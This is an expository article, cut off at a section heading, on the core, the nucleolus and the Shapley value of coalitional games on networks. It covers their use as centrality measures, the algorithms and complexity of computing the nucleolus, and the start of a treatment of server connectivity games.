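# The core and the nucleolus of games on networks, and their use as centrality measures

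## Coalitional games, the core, the nucleolus and centrality

Cooperative game theory studies players who can make binding agreements. Its basic model, the coalitional game, specifies how much each group of players could earn without help from anyone else, but not the players' moves or strategies. The core and the nucleolus are two answers to the question of how all the players together should divide their total. The core is the set of divisions that give every group at least as much as it could earn alone. The nucleolus is a single division. It makes the worst-off group, relative to what that group could earn alone, as well off as possible, then does the same for the next worst-off group, and so on.

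Such games arise naturally on networks. The players can be nodes (computers, people, countries along a pipeline) or links, and a group's value depends on what it can do on the network, such as carry traffic, form trading pairs or stay connected. Dividing the total value among the players gives each one a number. These numbers can be used to rank the nodes or links by importance, which makes them what network scientists call a centrality measure. It is not obvious that the nucleolus makes a good one, since a stable split of money need not give a useful ranking of nodes.

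John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded cooperative game theory in the 1940s. Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953, and Donald Gillies studied the core in his Princeton thesis the same year. Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley in 1967 worked out which games have a nonempty core. David Schmeidler introduced the nucleolus in 1969.

### Coalitional games

A coalitional game consists of a finite set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of N, with v(∅) = 0. Each subset is called a coalition, and N is the grand coalition. Textbooks call v the characteristic function; "value function" is a plainer name. There are 2ⁿ coalitions, so listing v for a game with 20 players takes about a million numbers. Network games don't need such a list, because a short rule computes every value from the network.

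A small example will do for most of the definitions. Three players earn nothing alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 8, players 1 and 3 earn 4, players 2 and 3 earn 2, and all three earn 12. In symbols, with v(12) short for v({1,2}):

v(1) = v(2) = v(3) = 0, v(12) = 8, v(13) = 4, v(23) = 2, v(123) = 12.

A game is superadditive if v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) whenever S and T have no member in common, so merging two separate coalitions never reduces their total value. It is convex if v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all S and T. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is the value i adds by joining, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Equivalently, a game is convex if no player's marginal contribution shrinks as the coalition grows. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a snowballing effect. The three-player game is convex. Player 1,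 for example, adds nothing to the empty coalition, 8 to player 2, 4 to player 3, and 10 to the two of them together.

In a simple game every coalition is worth either 0 or 1, and the coalitions worth 1 are the winning ones. The standard example is majority voting among three people, where any two win and one alone loses. This game is superadditive, but it is not convex because v(12) + v(13) = 2 exceeds v(123) + v(1) = 1. A player who belongs to every winning coalition is a veto player, and this game has none.

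### The core

An allocation is a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ) of payoffs that add up to v(N). We write x(S) for the total payoff to the members of S. An allocation is individually rational if xᵢ ≥ v({i}) for every player i, so nobody gets less than they could earn alone.

The excess of a coalition S at the allocation x is

e(S, x) = x(S) − v(S),

which is what S gets beyond what it could secure on its own. A negative excess means that the members of S could leave, earn v(S), and each come out ahead. Much of the literature uses the opposite sign. Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Cooperative games with uncertainty*, for instance, write v(S) − x(S) and read it as the dissatisfaction of S. Wherever one convention maximises the smallest excess, the other minimises the largest, and the resulting allocations are the same.

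The core is the set of allocations at which no coalition has a negative excess:

core = { x : x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S }.

In the three-player game the total is 12, so players 1 and 2 together get at least 8 exactly when player 3 gets at most 4. Likewise, player 2 can get at most 8 and player 1 at most 10. With the condition that no payoff is negative, these limits give a pentagon with corners (0, 8, 4), (8, 0, 4), (10, 0, 2), (10, 2, 0) and (4, 8, 0). The equal split (4, 4, 4) lies on an edge of the pentagon, because players 1 and 2 then get exactly the 8 they could earn without player 3.

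Each of these corners comes from an order in which the players enter a room one at a time, with each player receiving their marginal contribution to those already inside. In the order 2, 3, 1, player 2 gets 0, player 3 gets 2 and player 1 gets 10, which gives the corner (10, 0, 2). Grabisch and Lorenzini note that in a convex game the payoff vectors obtained this way are exactly the corners of the core. The six orders here give only five corners, because the orders 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 both lead to (0, 8, 4).

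This core does not give a single ranking of the players, because it contains both (0, 8, 4), where player 1 comes last, and (10, 2, 0), where player 1 comes first.

A core can also be empty. In majority voting each pair demands at least 1. Adding the three demands counts every player twice, so twice the total would have to be at least 3, but the total is 1. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem turns this kind of argument into an exact test. Call a collection of coalitions balanced if there are positive weights λ(S), one for each coalition in the collection, such that for every player the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. One can think of the weights as a timetable. Coalition S runs for a fraction λ(S) of the day, all its members work in it during that time, and every player's day is exactly full. The theorem is that the core is non-empty if and only if

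Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N) for every balanced collection,

where the sum runs over the coalitions in the collection. In other words, no timetable of part-time coalitions earns more than the grand coalition working all day.

The condition is necessary because, if x is in the core, then Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ Σ λ(S) x(S), and the right-hand side counts each player's payoff with total weight 1, so it equals x(N) = v(N). Sufficiency follows from linear programming duality. It is enough to check balanced collections that contain no smaller balanced collection. With three players, these are the partitions of N and the set of three pairs with weight ½ each. In the three-player game, the best partition into smaller groups gives 8 and the three pairs give (8 + 4 + 2)/2 = 7, both less than v(N) = 12, so the core is nonempty. In majority voting, the three pairs give 3/2, which is more than v(N) = 1, so the core is empty.

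The least core covers both situations. It is the set of allocations that make the smallest excess as large as possible:

least core = the allocations x that maximise min e(S, x), the minimum being over all coalitions S other than ∅ and N.

The definition leaves out the empty coalition and the grand coalition because their excess is always zero. If the core is non-empty, the least core contains the core allocations that maximise the smallest amount by which any other coalition's payoff exceeds its value. If the core is empty, the least core contains the allocations that minimise the largest shortfall. In majority voting, the only such allocation is an equal three-way split, which gives each pair 1/3 less than its value.

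### The nucleolus

Many allocations can tie on the smallest excess, and the nucleolus breaks the ties by looking further. For an allocation x, take the excesses of all coalitions other than ∅ and N and write them in increasing order:

θ(x) = (θ₁(x), θ₂(x), …), with θ₁(x) ≤ θ₂(x) ≤ …

Of two allocations, the better one has the larger number at the first place where their lists differ. The nucleolus is the best individually rational allocation in this order. Gains to better-off coalitions, however large, cannot make up for a loss to a worse-off one.

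Without the condition of individual rationality, the same procedure gives the prenucleolus, which protects the claims of single players no more than those of other coalitions. The prenucleolus always exists. The nucleolus exists whenever there is an individually rational allocation, that is, whenever the values of the single players add up to no more than v(N). Each consists of exactly one allocation. This is their main practical advantage over the core, which may be empty or, as in the three-player game, so large that it does not help to choose an allocation. When the core is non-empty, the prenucleolus and the nucleolus coincide and lie inside it, because the first comparison rules out any allocation with a negative excess.

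For the three-player game the nucleolus is (6, 4, 2). Finding it takes a sequence of linear programs. Its excesses, in increasing order, are 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 6. No allocation has a smallest excess above 2, because the excesses of player 3 and the pair {1, 2} always add up to 12 − 8 = 4, so at least one of them is at most 2.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is the nucleolus's main competitor. It starts from contributions, where the nucleolus starts from complaints. Take the procedure in which players enter a room one by one and collect their marginal contributions, and average over all n! orders. Grouping together the orders in which the same players come before i gives

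φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. In the three-player game, player 1 collects 0, 0, 8, 10, 4 and 10 in the six orders, an average of 16/3. The whole allocation is (16/3, 13/3, 7/3).

The Shapley value can also be computed from Harsanyi dividends, which is often quicker on networks. The Harsanyi dividend of a coalition is its value minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions within it. In the example, the pairs have dividends of 8, 4 and 2, and the trio has 12 − (8 + 4 + 2) = −2. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its coalition, so player 1 gets 8/2 + 4/2 − 2/3 = 16/3.

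| Coalition | Value | Excess at (4, 4, 4) | Excess at the Shapley value | Excess at the nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 4 | 16/3 | 6 |
| {2} | 0 | 4 | 13/3 | 4 |
| {3} | 0 | 4 | 7/3 | 2 |
| {1, 2} | 8 | 0 | 5/3 | 2 |
| {1, 3} | 4 | 4 | 11/3 | 4 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 6 | 14/3 | 4 |

The Shapley value and the nucleolus rank the players in the same order here and give them similar payoffs. The difference is in the row for {1, 2}, where the excess is 5/3 under the Shapley value. The nucleolus gives 1/3 less to player 3, which raises this excess to 2.

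The gap can be much wider. In one simple game, player 1 wins with player 2, player 3, or both, and no other coalition wins. The Shapley value is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), because player 1 completes the winning coalition in every order except the two where player 1 comes first. The core contains only (1, 0, 0), because if player 2 received anything, players 1 and 3 could do better without player 2, and likewise for player 3. The nucleolus is therefore also (1, 0, 0), while the Shapley value lies outside the core. This cannot happen in a convex game, where the Shapley value is an average of the core's corners.

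Most users favor the Shapley value because of a theorem Shapley proved in 1953. It shows that the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing v(N) that satisfies four conditions: the payoffs add up to v(N), they do not depend on the players' names, a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing, and each player's payoff in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's payoffs in the two games. The nucleolus violates the last condition, and it can also violate some monotonicity and fairness conditions that matter for a ranking.

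### From payoffs to centrality

Three centrality measures are standard in network science. The degree of a node is the number of its neighbours. Closeness ranks nodes by the sum of their distances to all other nodes, with smaller sums ranking higher. The betweenness of a node is the sum, over all pairs of other nodes, of the fraction of shortest paths between the pair that pass through it.

The star is the smallest network in which it is clear which node should be the most central. It has four nodes, and its only links join the centre to each of three leaves. The centre has degree 3 and each leaf has degree 1. The centre's distances to the other nodes add up to 3, and a leaf's add up to 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. All three pairs of leaves communicate through the centre and none through a leaf, so the centre's betweenness is 3 and each leaf's is 0. Skibski, Michalak and Rahwan (2018), in *Axiomatic Characterization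 of Game-Theoretic Centrality*, observe that most centrality measures reach their maximum at the centre of a star, and one axiomatic treatment requires this, so a measure that does not rank the centre first needs justification.

Scores for single nodes cannot capture how nodes perform in groups, as an example from Tarkowski and colleagues shows. In a delivery network, parcels always take a shortest route, and someone wants to intercept them by planting moles at nodes. The best places for one mole are two nodes, a and b, each of which lies on 44 shortest paths. With two moles, a and b are a poor choice because they lie largely on the same paths and together control only 56, while either of them paired with a third node, c, controls 80. For defence, c ranks above a and b. If two nodes chosen at random hold moles and an inspector can clean only one of them, cleaning c frees 24¾ paths on average,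 while cleaning a or b frees 16¾.

A network with n nodes has 2ⁿ groups to score, but most users want a ranking of nodes. Coalitional games can turn the group scores into such a ranking. Tarkowski and colleagues define a game-theoretic centrality as a pair consisting of a group centrality, which assigns a value function on sets of nodes to every network, and a solution concept, which divides the total among the players of a coalitional game. A node's centrality is its payoff. Skibski and colleagues give essentially the same definition and allow any function from games to payoff vectors as the division rule, so the nucleolus qualifies, as does the Shapley value. The core qualifies only where it contains a single allocation.

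Skibski and colleagues prove that every centrality measure, game-theoretic in origin or not, arises from such a pair. Given any measure, let the value of a group be the sum of its members' scores. A node then adds exactly its own score to every group it joins, so its Shapley value equals that score. The same construction works for the nucleolus. An individually rational allocation must give every node at least its own score, and the total is the sum of the scores, so the only such allocation gives each node exactly its score. Calling a measure game-theoretic therefore guarantees nothing about its ranking, which depends on the choice of value function and how the division rule treats it.

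With an unsuitable value function, the nucleolus may not exist. Group betweenness, one of the group centralities that Tarkowski and colleagues list, counts the shortest paths between nodes outside a group that pass through the group. On the star with three leaves, counting each pair once, the centre alone is worth 3 and the whole network is worth 0, since no nodes remain outside it. No allocation of 0 can give the centre at least 3 and each leaf at least 0, so the nucleolus does not exist. The prenucleolus does exist, and gives 3/2 to the centre and −1/2 to each leaf. The Shapley value gives 1 and −1/3. Both rank the centre first, but it is hard to say what a leaf's negative payoff measures. Skibski and colleagues cite group betweenness when they question whether centralities should add up to the value of the grand coalition.

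Even with a well-behaved value function, the choice of division rule can determine whether the nodes are ranked at all. *The Bonacich Shapley centrality* (Allouch, Meca and Polotskaya, 2021) builds a game on Bonacich centrality, which counts the walks that start at a node and gives a walk of k steps the weight δᵏ, for some small enough δ. A coalition is worth the sum of its members' Bonacich centralities in the network they form by themselves. Allouch and colleagues prove that this game is always convex and that the Bonacich centralities of the full network are a core allocation.

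In a network of three nodes in a row with δ = ½, a single node is worth 1, the middle node with one end is worth 4, the two ends are worth 2, and all three nodes are worth 10. Bonacich centrality gives 4 to the middle node and 3 to each end, and at this δ the Shapley value is the same. The nucleolus gives 10/3 to each node. The excesses of the three single nodes add up to 10 − 3 = 7, so the smallest is at most 7/3, and only the equal split attains that. Every pair has a larger excess under the equal split, so the equal split is the nucleolus. Both allocations are in the core. The middle node has no advantage under the nucleolus because the smallest excesses are those of single nodes, which are all worth the same. I would not call this a defect in a rule for sharing money, but it is awkward for a centrality measure.

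In practice, nearly everyone uses the Shapley value as the division rule. Most of the measures that Skibski and colleagues survey are based on it, including rankings of terrorists, of genes, and of the network devices that an operator can put to sleep to save energy. Recent papers still use it. Dharmawan (2026), in *Sphere of Influence Centrality via Shapley Values*, scores nodes by their expected marginal contribution to random coalitions. *Group Vitality Indices* (2026) links centrality to the Shapley value and its extensions from single players to groups. *A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks* (2026) derives fast formulas for the Shapley value and the related Banzhaf value, which averages marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition.

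The largest catalogue of centrality measures, Shvydun's *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), supports the same conclusion. It lists 409 measures by name. Two of the names include the Shapley value, and none includes the nucleolus or the core of a game. In the several names that contain "core" or "coreness", the term refers to the k-core, the part of a network that remains after repeatedly removing nodes with fewer than k links. The entry "game centrality" measures how far one defector's behaviour spreads when neighbours play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and does not involve coalitions. Shvydun does not claim that the list is complete, so the absence is evidence that such measures are rare, but some may exist outside the list. For example, Holger Meinhardt's 2021 working paper on the network of Florentine families uses the pre-kernel, a set of allocations that always contains the prenucleolus.

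Ease of computation probably explains much of this. Shvydun's entry on the Shapley value gives formulas for several value functions that count the nodes near a group, and these formulas need little more than the degrees of a node and its neighbours. The nucleolus is rarely as easy to compute, because its definition compares the excesses of all 2ⁿ coalitions.

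## How the nucleolus is computed

The standard way to compute the nucleolus is to solve a sequence of linear programs, which are problems of maximising a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Chen, Lu and Zhang (2012), in *Computing the Nucleolus of Matching, Cover and Clique Games*, credit this method to Kopelowitz (1967) and to Maschler, Peleg and Shapley (1979).

### A sequence of linear programs

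In round 1, one chooses an allocation x and a number ε to

maximise ε subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) + ε for every coalition S other than ∅ and N, and x(N) = v(N).

At the optimum, ε is the largest value the smallest excess can take, and the optimal allocations form the least core. If the least core contains a single allocation, that allocation is the nucleolus. Otherwise, some coalitions, called fixed, receive the same payoff at every allocation in the least core, and the rest are free. Round 2 restricts x to the least core and maximises the smallest excess among the free coalitions. It drops the inequalities of the fixed coalitions because later rounds cannot change their excesses. Further rounds repeat this until one allocation remains.

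Every round fixes at least one new coalition. To see why, suppose that each free coalition had more than the optimal ε at some optimal allocation. The average of these allocations would also be optimal and would give every free coalition more than ε, so ε could have been larger, which contradicts its optimality. Each newly fixed coalition adds an equation that lowers the dimension of the set of remaining allocations. This set starts with dimension n − 1, so n − 1 rounds are enough, though many papers give the looser bound of n.

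In the three-player game with v(12) = 8, v(13) = 4, v(23) = 2 and v(123) = 12, the excesses of player 3 and the pair {1, 2} always add up to 4. The smaller one is therefore largest when both equal 2, at x₃ = 2. The other coalitions have excesses of at least 2 as long as player 1 gets between 4 and 8, so the least core is the line segment from (4, 6, 2) to (8, 2, 2). Round 1 has fixed player 3's payoff at 2 and the total payoff of the pair {1, 2} at 10.

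Four coalitions are still free. With x₂ = 10 − x₁, their excesses are x₁ for {1}, 10 − x₁ for {2}, x₁ − 2 for {1, 3} and 10 − x₁ for {2, 3}. The smallest of these is largest when x₁ − 2 = 10 − x₁, so x₁ = 6 and the smallest excess is 4. This gives the nucleolus (6, 4, 2) after two rounds.

It is easy to fix the wrong coalitions. Software for linear programs often returns a corner of the solution set, such as (4, 6, 2), where the coalition {1, 3} also has an excess of exactly 2, although it has more elsewhere in the least core. Fixing {1, 3} at this point would end the computation at (4, 6, 2), which is not the nucleolus. Chen and colleagues give a safe check, which is to maximise and then minimise x(S) over the current set of allocations and treat S as fixed only if the two results agree.

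The programs above compute the prenucleolus. To compute the nucleolus, one adds the condition xᵢ ≥ v({i}) at the start, as Liu, Xiao and Fang (2026) do in *The Core and the Nucleolus of S-T Transversal Games*. They also keep the empty coalition in round 1. Its excess is always zero, so their first round returns the whole core whenever the core is non-empty. The least core then appears only later, but the final answer is the same. In their game, whose players are the links of a network, two rounds are enough whenever the core is non-empty.

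### Kohlberg's test

The structure of a network sometimes suggests what the nucleolus should be, and a test that Kohlberg found in 1971 can check the guess exactly. It uses the balanced collections of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. A collection of coalitions is balanced if they can be given positive weights such that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. An allocation x is the prenucleolus if and only if, for every level t, the coalitions with an excess of at most t form a balanced collection. The test excludes ∅ and N, and it starts at the smallest excess because no coalitions qualify below that level.

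The reason is that a transfer of money among the players cannot help one coalition in a balanced collection without hurting another. When the coalitions' gains are added up using the balancing weights, each player's gain or loss counts with total weight 1, so the sum is zero. Therefore, if no coalition loses, none gains. If the collection is not balanced, then by linear programming duality some transfer helps at least one of its coalitions and hurts none. A small enough transfer of this kind improves the sorted list of excesses.

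At (6, 4, 2), the coalitions with an excess of 2 are {3} and {1, 2}, which are balanced with weights of 1 each. Level 4 adds {2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and the larger collection is balanced with weights of ½ on {1, 2} and {1, 3} and ¼ on the other three. Level 6 includes all the coalitions, which are always balanced together, so the allocation passes the test.

The allocation (7, 3, 2) is also in the least core, and it passes the test at level 2. At level 3 the collection is {3}, {1, 2}, {2} and {2, 3}. Player 1 belongs only to {1, 2}, so that coalition must have weight 1, which leaves no weight for {2} and {2, 3}, the other coalitions that contain player 2. The allocation therefore fails at level 3, and the failure shows what to change. Moving money from player 1 to player 2 raises the excesses of {2} and {2, 3} and does not change those of {3} and {1, 2}.

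*Simplifying the Kohlberg Criterion on the Nucleolus* (Nguyen, 2016) states the version of the criterion for the nucleolus, which also allows weights on single players who get exactly what they could earn alone, because individual rationality forbids giving them less.

The test still requires sorting 2ⁿ coalitions. Nguyen reports that this becomes slow above 15 players and almost impossible in general above 25. He reduces the number of levels to at most n − 1 by skipping every coalition whose payoff follows from the payoffs of coalitions that have already passed. A reply under the same title, *Simplifying the Kohlberg Criterion on the Nucleolus* (2017), argues that his algorithm confuses coalitions with the vectors that represent them and makes incorrect selections. The idea behind the reduction is sound, at least for the prenucleolus. If a transfer leaves the payoffs of {1, 2} and {2} unchanged,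 it also leaves the payoff of {1} unchanged, so {1} needs no separate check. But each level still requires a search for the remaining coalitions with the smallest excess, which is the slowest step.

### Finding the worst-treated coalition

With 100 players, round 1 has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ inequalities. No computer can store them all, but it doesn't need to if it has a separation oracle, a routine that takes a proposed solution and either confirms that all the inequalities hold or returns one that fails. For round 1, the oracle finds the coalition with the smallest excess at x. If that excess is at least ε, so is every other coalition's.

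The ellipsoid method, which Khachiyan applied to linear programming in 1979, requires only such a routine. It starts with an ellipsoid large enough to contain all the solutions and tests its centre. If the centre violates an inequality, the method discards the half of the ellipsoid that the inequality rules out. If the centre satisfies all the inequalities, the method discards the half where the objective is worse. In both cases it encloses the remaining half in a new ellipsoid of smaller volume and repeats the test. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver showed in 1981 that a polynomial-time algorithm for separation gives one for optimisation, and vice versa. Polynomial time means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input.

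This search is often easier on a network, because the worst-treated coalition may be a shortest path or a minimum-cost flow, which standard algorithms find quickly. *A General Framework for Computing the Nucleolus Via Dynamic Programming* (2020) calls the search the minimum excess coalition problem and covers games in which dynamic programming can solve it by building up the answer from the answers to smaller problems.

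From round 2 onwards the search is harder, because the oracle must find the worst-treated coalition among those still free. Chen and colleagues give an example from fractional matching games, in which players divide their time among partners. In round 1 the oracle only needs to check single players and linked pairs, because every larger coalition's excess is at least as large as one of theirs. In round 2 this is no longer enough. In a network of four players A, B, C and D, checking only these coalitions gives 5/3 each to A and C and 1/3 each to B and D, with an apparent smallest free excess of 1/3. But the trio A, B and C is worth 7/2 and receives 11/3, so its excess is only 1/6. Chen and colleagues add certain paths to the list of coalitions to fix this.

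Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Flow Games with Public Arcs*, give a general theorem about when the whole sequence runs in polynomial time. To state it, write each coalition as a vector with a 1 for every member and a 0 for everyone else. A coalition is fixed exactly when its vector lies in a certain linear subspace L. In the three-player game, L after round 1 consists of the vectors of the form (a, a, b), which include those of {3} and {1, 2} but not those of the four free coalitions. The theorem has three conditions:

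1. The least core has a polynomial-time separation oracle.
2. Every value v(S) is a rational number that takes at most φ bits to write down.
3. Given any rational allocation in the least core and any subspace L that contains the vector of N, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the smallest excess among the coalitions outside L, and a coalition that has it.

If all three hold, one can compute the prenucleolus in time polynomial in n and φ. Lu and colleagues call it the "nucleolus", but their definition omits individual rationality.

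The proof constructs each round's oracle from the previous round's. Given an allocation x, the oracle first checks whether x solves the previous round. If it does, the oracle finds the worst-treated free coalition, and if that coalition's excess is below the target, x violates its inequality. The length of the values is limited because the ellipsoid method slows down as numbers get longer. Lu and colleagues combine all the rounds into one system with at most 2n variables and use it to show that the optimal values of ε stay short.

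In practice, the third condition determines whether the method works. A search that finds the minimum excess over all coalitions may fail when some coalitions are excluded, just as finding the second-best route through a network can take more work than finding the best.

### The general complexity of the problem

For most of the games in later sections, a short rule computes v(S) from the network. Researchers usually describe the difficulty of problems about such games using classes of yes-or-no questions. P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, a route that visits every node of a network exactly once proves that such a route exists. co-NP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. A problem is complete for a class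 if it belongs to the class and a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem in the class. Hardly anyone expects fast algorithms for the complete problems of NP or co-NP.

Deciding whether a given allocation is in the core belongs to co-NP, because a single coalition with a negative excess proves that the allocation is outside the core. Deciding whether the core is non-empty also belongs to co-NP. By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, a balanced collection of coalitions whose weighted total value exceeds v(N) proves that the core is empty, and n coalitions are always enough for such a proof.

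Deng and Papadimitriou showed that both problems are co-NP-complete for graph games, in which a coalition is worth the total weight of the links among its members. Greco, Malizia and colleagues (2008) proved in *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* that both problems are in co-NP for any compactly described game whose values can be computed in polynomial time. The problems are also in co-NP for some games whose values are hard to compute, such as those based on scheduling or routing problems.

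The nucleolus is even harder to compute. In *The Complexity of the Nucleolus in Compact Games* (2014), Greco, Malizia and colleagues show that for every class of compactly described games, the problem is in Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it received instant answers to questions in NP. They also show that the problem is as hard as any in Δ₂ᵖ even for graph games.

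Yet the prenucleolus of a graph game is easy to compute. The nucleolus is harder only because it requires that no player gets less than they could earn alone. This difficulty arises only when some links have negative weight, since otherwise the core is non-empty and the two solutions coincide. Greco and colleagues interpret their result as a measure of the extra computation needed to guarantee voluntary participation. A centrality measure doesn't need this guarantee, which is a good reason to prefer the prenucleolus for that purpose.

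These are worst-case results for broad families, so many special cases can still be easy. Greco and colleagues point to games whose players belong to a small number of known types. A coalition's worth then depends only on how many players of each type it contains. With k types there are at most (n + 1)ᵏ possibilities, which is manageable when k is small. Network games include both hard and easy cases. For example, the nucleolus is NP-hard to compute for flow games with unequal capacities but easy when all capacities are equal.

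### Why convex games are easier

Convex games are the largest well-known family in which the nucleolus is always computable in polynomial time. In such a game the excess x(S) − v(S) is a submodular function of S, meaning that it satisfies the convexity inequality with the direction reversed, and submodular functions can be minimised in polynomial time. To find the smallest excess among coalitions other than ∅ and N, one minimises over the coalitions that contain player i but not player j, for every ordered pair (i, j), and takes the smallest result.

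This solves round 1. For the later rounds, Faigle, Kern and Kuipers use the prekernel to avoid the search among free coalitions. Their 2001 paper, *On the computation of the nucleolus of a cooperative game*, generalises an earlier result by Kuipers on convex games. For two players i and j, let sᵢⱼ be the smallest excess among the coalitions that contain i but not j. The prekernel is the set of allocations at which sᵢⱼ = sⱼᵢ for every pair. It always contains the prenucleolus, and in a convex game it contains only the prenucleolus. Faigle, Kern and Kuipers show that anyone who can efficiently compute the smallest excess for every allocation can also efficiently find an allocation in both the prekernel and the least core. If the prekernel contains exactly one core allocation, that allocation is the nucleolus.

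Their algorithm combines the ellipsoid method with a scheme by Maschler that repeatedly takes the pair of players with the largest gap between sᵢⱼ and sⱼᵢ and transfers half the gap from one to the other. In the three-player game, suppose the scheme starts from the equal split (4, 4, 4). Then s₁₃, the smallest excess among coalitions that contain player 1 but not player 3, is 0, for {1, 2}, and s₃₁ is 4. No pair has a larger gap, so player 3 transfers 2 to player 1. The result, (6, 4, 2), is the nucleolus. Most games need more than one transfer, and the transfers can go on forever while getting smaller and smaller.

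Meinhardt (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus*, calls this a major theoretical breakthrough but doubts its practical use, because the ellipsoid method is unstable in the rounded arithmetic computers normally use. He favours his own method, which solves a series of linear equations to find a point of the prekernel, typically in about n + 1 steps. If the prekernel is a single point, that point is the prenucleolus.

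*Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (Maggiorano, Sosso and Stauffer, 2025) avoids the ellipsoid method by splitting the game into smaller ones. In the three-player game, round 1 fixes player 3's payoff at 2. Players 1 and 2 then share 10 in a reduced game, where each can act alone or hire player 3 for 2. Without the other, player 1 can earn v(13) − 2 = 2 and player 2 can earn v(23) − 2 = 0. The nucleolus of a two-player game gives each player this amount plus half of the surplus. The surplus is 10 − 2 − 0 = 8, so player 1 gets 6 and player 2 gets 4.

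Kuipers had already proposed an algorithm of this kind in an unpublished manuscript, but Maggiorano and colleagues found an error in it. After several splits, Kuipers's algorithm lets a group hire either all of the departed players or none of them. In a four-player counterexample where the payoffs of players 3 and 4 are fixed at 2 each, player 2 earns most by hiring player 3 alone. The algorithm excludes this option and gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 3 each, while the nucleolus gives them 5/2 and 7/2. The corrected algorithm uses another submodular minimisation to find the best set of players to hire.

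Meinhardt also rejects the corrected algorithm, arguing that reduced games cannot single out the nucleolus because the core and the prekernel are also consistent with them. This is true of reduced games in general, but it does not seem to affect the algorithm. Each split uses a payoff that is the same throughout the least core, so there is no choice to make, and the nucleolus restricted to the remaining players is the nucleolus of their reduced game.

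The known polynomial bounds for these algorithms are high. With the best known bound for submodular minimisation, the algorithm of Maggiorano and colleagues may need on the order of n¹⁸ evaluations of v, which, ignoring constants, is more than 2ⁿ for games with up to about 125 players. Their preliminary estimate for the ellipsoid-based algorithm is higher, at n²¹ or more. They expect that neither bound is tight, and actual running times may be far lower.

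### Sampling coalitions in large games

For a large game without useful structure, the remaining option is approximation. Yan and Procaccia proposed drawing coalitions at random and solving the round 1 program with only the inequalities for those coalitions. They proved that, with high probability, the error shrinks as the sample grows. But the linear program still has to be solved, and it grows with the sample.

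In *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024) avoid the linear program. Their simplest algorithm fixes a target for the smallest excess and goes through the coalitions in turn. If a coalition's excess is below the target by d, the algorithm gives each member an extra d divided by the coalition's size, then adjusts the allocation to bring the total back to v(N). The allocations converge to one that meets the target, if one exists. Their main algorithm, Core Lagrangian, uses random batches of coalitions and adjusts the target as it runs.

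The tests of Core Lagrangian used weighted voting games with 100 players, in which a coalition wins if its members' weights reach a quota. Each weight was a random whole number from 1 to 100, and the quota was between 10% and 90% of the expected total weight. The rival method solved linear programs with 500 to 16,000 sampled coalitions, and Core Lagrangian ran for the same length of time. Averaged over 2,500 games, Core Lagrangian came significantly closer to the least core, but the rival method sometimes did better with quotas near 50%.

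Both methods were scored on a sample of 50,000 coalitions because checking all 2¹⁰⁰ is infeasible. The worst-treated coalition may well be outside the sample, so the reported errors are lower bounds. Gemp and colleagues prove that the error of Core Lagrangian falls in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. But the quantity it estimates from each batch is a sum over all 2ⁿ coalitions, and the proof requires only that the variance of the estimates is finite, so the constant in front of 1/√T could be enormous.

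In a 100-node network, the worst-treated coalition may be a pair of neighbours or a short path. If every coalition is equally likely to be drawn, a sample will almost never include such a small coalition, because nearly all the coalitions drawn will have between 35 and 65 members.

The larger problem for ranking nodes is that these methods approximate the least core, not the nucleolus. The least core of the three-player game contains both (4, 6, 2) and (8, 2, 2), which rank players 1 and 2 in opposite orders. Finding the nucleolus within the least core requires knowing which coalitions are fixed, which depends on exact equalities that sampling error hides. The Shapley value avoids this problem because it is an average, so one can estimate it by drawing random orders of the players and averaging their marginal contributions. Gemp and colleagues suggest that this may explain why it is so widely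 used.

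## Keeping servers connected: a game with only winning and losing groups

Random sampling makes the Shapley value easier to approximate than the nucleolus, but in some network games the nucleolus is easier to compute exactly. One example is the vertex connectivity game, which *Sharing Rewards in Cooperative Connectivity Games* (Bachrach, Porat and Rosenschein, 2013) uses to model a computer network whose servers have different owners.

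Certain servers, called primary, must be able to reach each other. Backbone servers never fail. The remaining servers are the players. A coalition wins, and is worth 1, if every pair of primary servers can communicate through the coalition's servers, the backbone and the primary servers themselves. Any other coalition is worth 0, so this is a simple game.

The model is used to divide a reward for keeping the primary servers connected and to find the servers whose failure would do the most damage. *Power and Stability in Connectivity Games* (Bachrach, Rosenschein and Porat, 2008) presented the first version, which concentrated on failures and used the Banzhaf index. A player's Banzhaf index is the fraction of coalitions of the other players that change from losing to winning when the player joins. If each server fails independently with probability ½, every set of surviving servers is equally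 likely. The index of server i is then the probability that the primary servers stay connected if i works, minus the probability that they stay connected if i fails. An administrator who can protect only one server should therefore choose the one with the highest index. The Shapley value suits a model in which servers fail one after another in random order.

### The veto-player theorem

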